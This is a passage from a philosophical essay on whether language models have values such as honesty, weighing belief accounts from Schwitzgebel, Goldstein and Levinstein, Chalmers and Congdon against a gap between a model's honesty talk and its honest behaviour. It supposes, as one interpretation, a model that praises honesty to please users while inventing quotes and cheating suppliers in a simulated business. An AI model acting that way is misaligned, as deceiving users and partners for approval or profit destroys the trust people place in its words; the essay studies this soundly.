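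Schwitzgebel replies by imagining a woman, Andi, in whose head a brain scanner finds a stored sentence that means "giraffes are born six feet tall." But if asked, she would guess no more than three feet. She would also assume that a man-sized giraffe wasn't a newborn, and be surprised if a zookeeper told her the truth. Schwitzgebel thinks most people would say she doesn't believe giraffes are born six feet tall. He also argues that this is the better way to classify her, because people attribute beliefs in order to predict, explain, praise and blame, and her dispositions are what matter for that. A model whose activations contained a strong representation of honesty, but which neither spoke nor acted honestly, would be a similar case. Most representationalists could agree, since they also require the representation to play the right role. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs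 Behavior* reports that Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions for a representation in a language model to count as a belief include accuracy and coherence. The coherence condition could also apply to values, but it is unclear what it would mean for a value to be accurate.

### If valuing is whatever best explains behavior

Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and desires if its behavior is complex enough and beliefs and desires best explain it, whatever is going on inside. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, apply this view and representationalism to language models and find the evidence inconclusive. Coding agents break a large goal into smaller ones, write programs, test them and revise their plans when something fails. But users set their goals, each session starts without memories of the last, and training to make models well-behaved may have given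 them only shallow tendencies that depend on the prompt.

Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat. It is hard to see a model as pursuing one goal by many means if a small change in wording makes it behave very differently. They discuss two replies, which have opposite consequences for a model at 80 and 30.

One reply is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and that its inconsistent statements are lies. On this interpretation, the model doesn't value honesty, even in an in-between way. It praises honesty because users like that, and it invents quotes because the business owner wants profit. Teaching such a model to say more pleasing things about honesty gives it no reason to stop inventing quotes, so the transfer ratio should be low. Tight coupling, shown by a high ratio, would count against this interpretation, though it wouldn't show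 which alternative is correct.

The other reply is that each session produces a different agent with its own beliefs and desires. The agent that plays chess on Tuesday has no interest in the poetry another agent wrote on Monday. If so, the agent that praises honesty in an interview isn't the one that cheats suppliers in a simulated business. The scores of 80 and 30 would describe two groups of agents, and neither group's valuing would have to be in-between.

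Chalmers reaches a similar view by a different argument in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. He says that language models have "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires," meaning that their behavior can be interpreted as that of something with beliefs and desires. He leaves open whether they have real beliefs and desires. Attributing a quasi-belief to a model therefore claims less than attributing a belief*, which sets aside only the question of experience. Chalmers also argues that the quasi-agent a user talks to is a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, not the abstract model or the hardware that runs it.

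Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that this sets the bar very low. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s that turned people's remarks into questions, could count as quasi-desiring to know more about them. Congdon feels that a modern model differs from ELIZA in quality, not degree. A multi-track view offers one way to describe the difference. ELIZA could ask questions but couldn't do anything else a curious person does, such as look something up or use an answer later, so it had no second track for its words to agree with.

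If quasi-agents belong to conversations, then fine-tuning changes which quasi-agents later conversations produce, not what any existing one values. A high transfer ratio means that training meant to produce better talkers also produces better bargainers, but it wouldn't show that any one of them has a less divided value. To test that, an experimenter would have to let the model finish bargaining and then interview it in the same conversation. Interviewing it first would raise the subject of honesty before the bargaining began.
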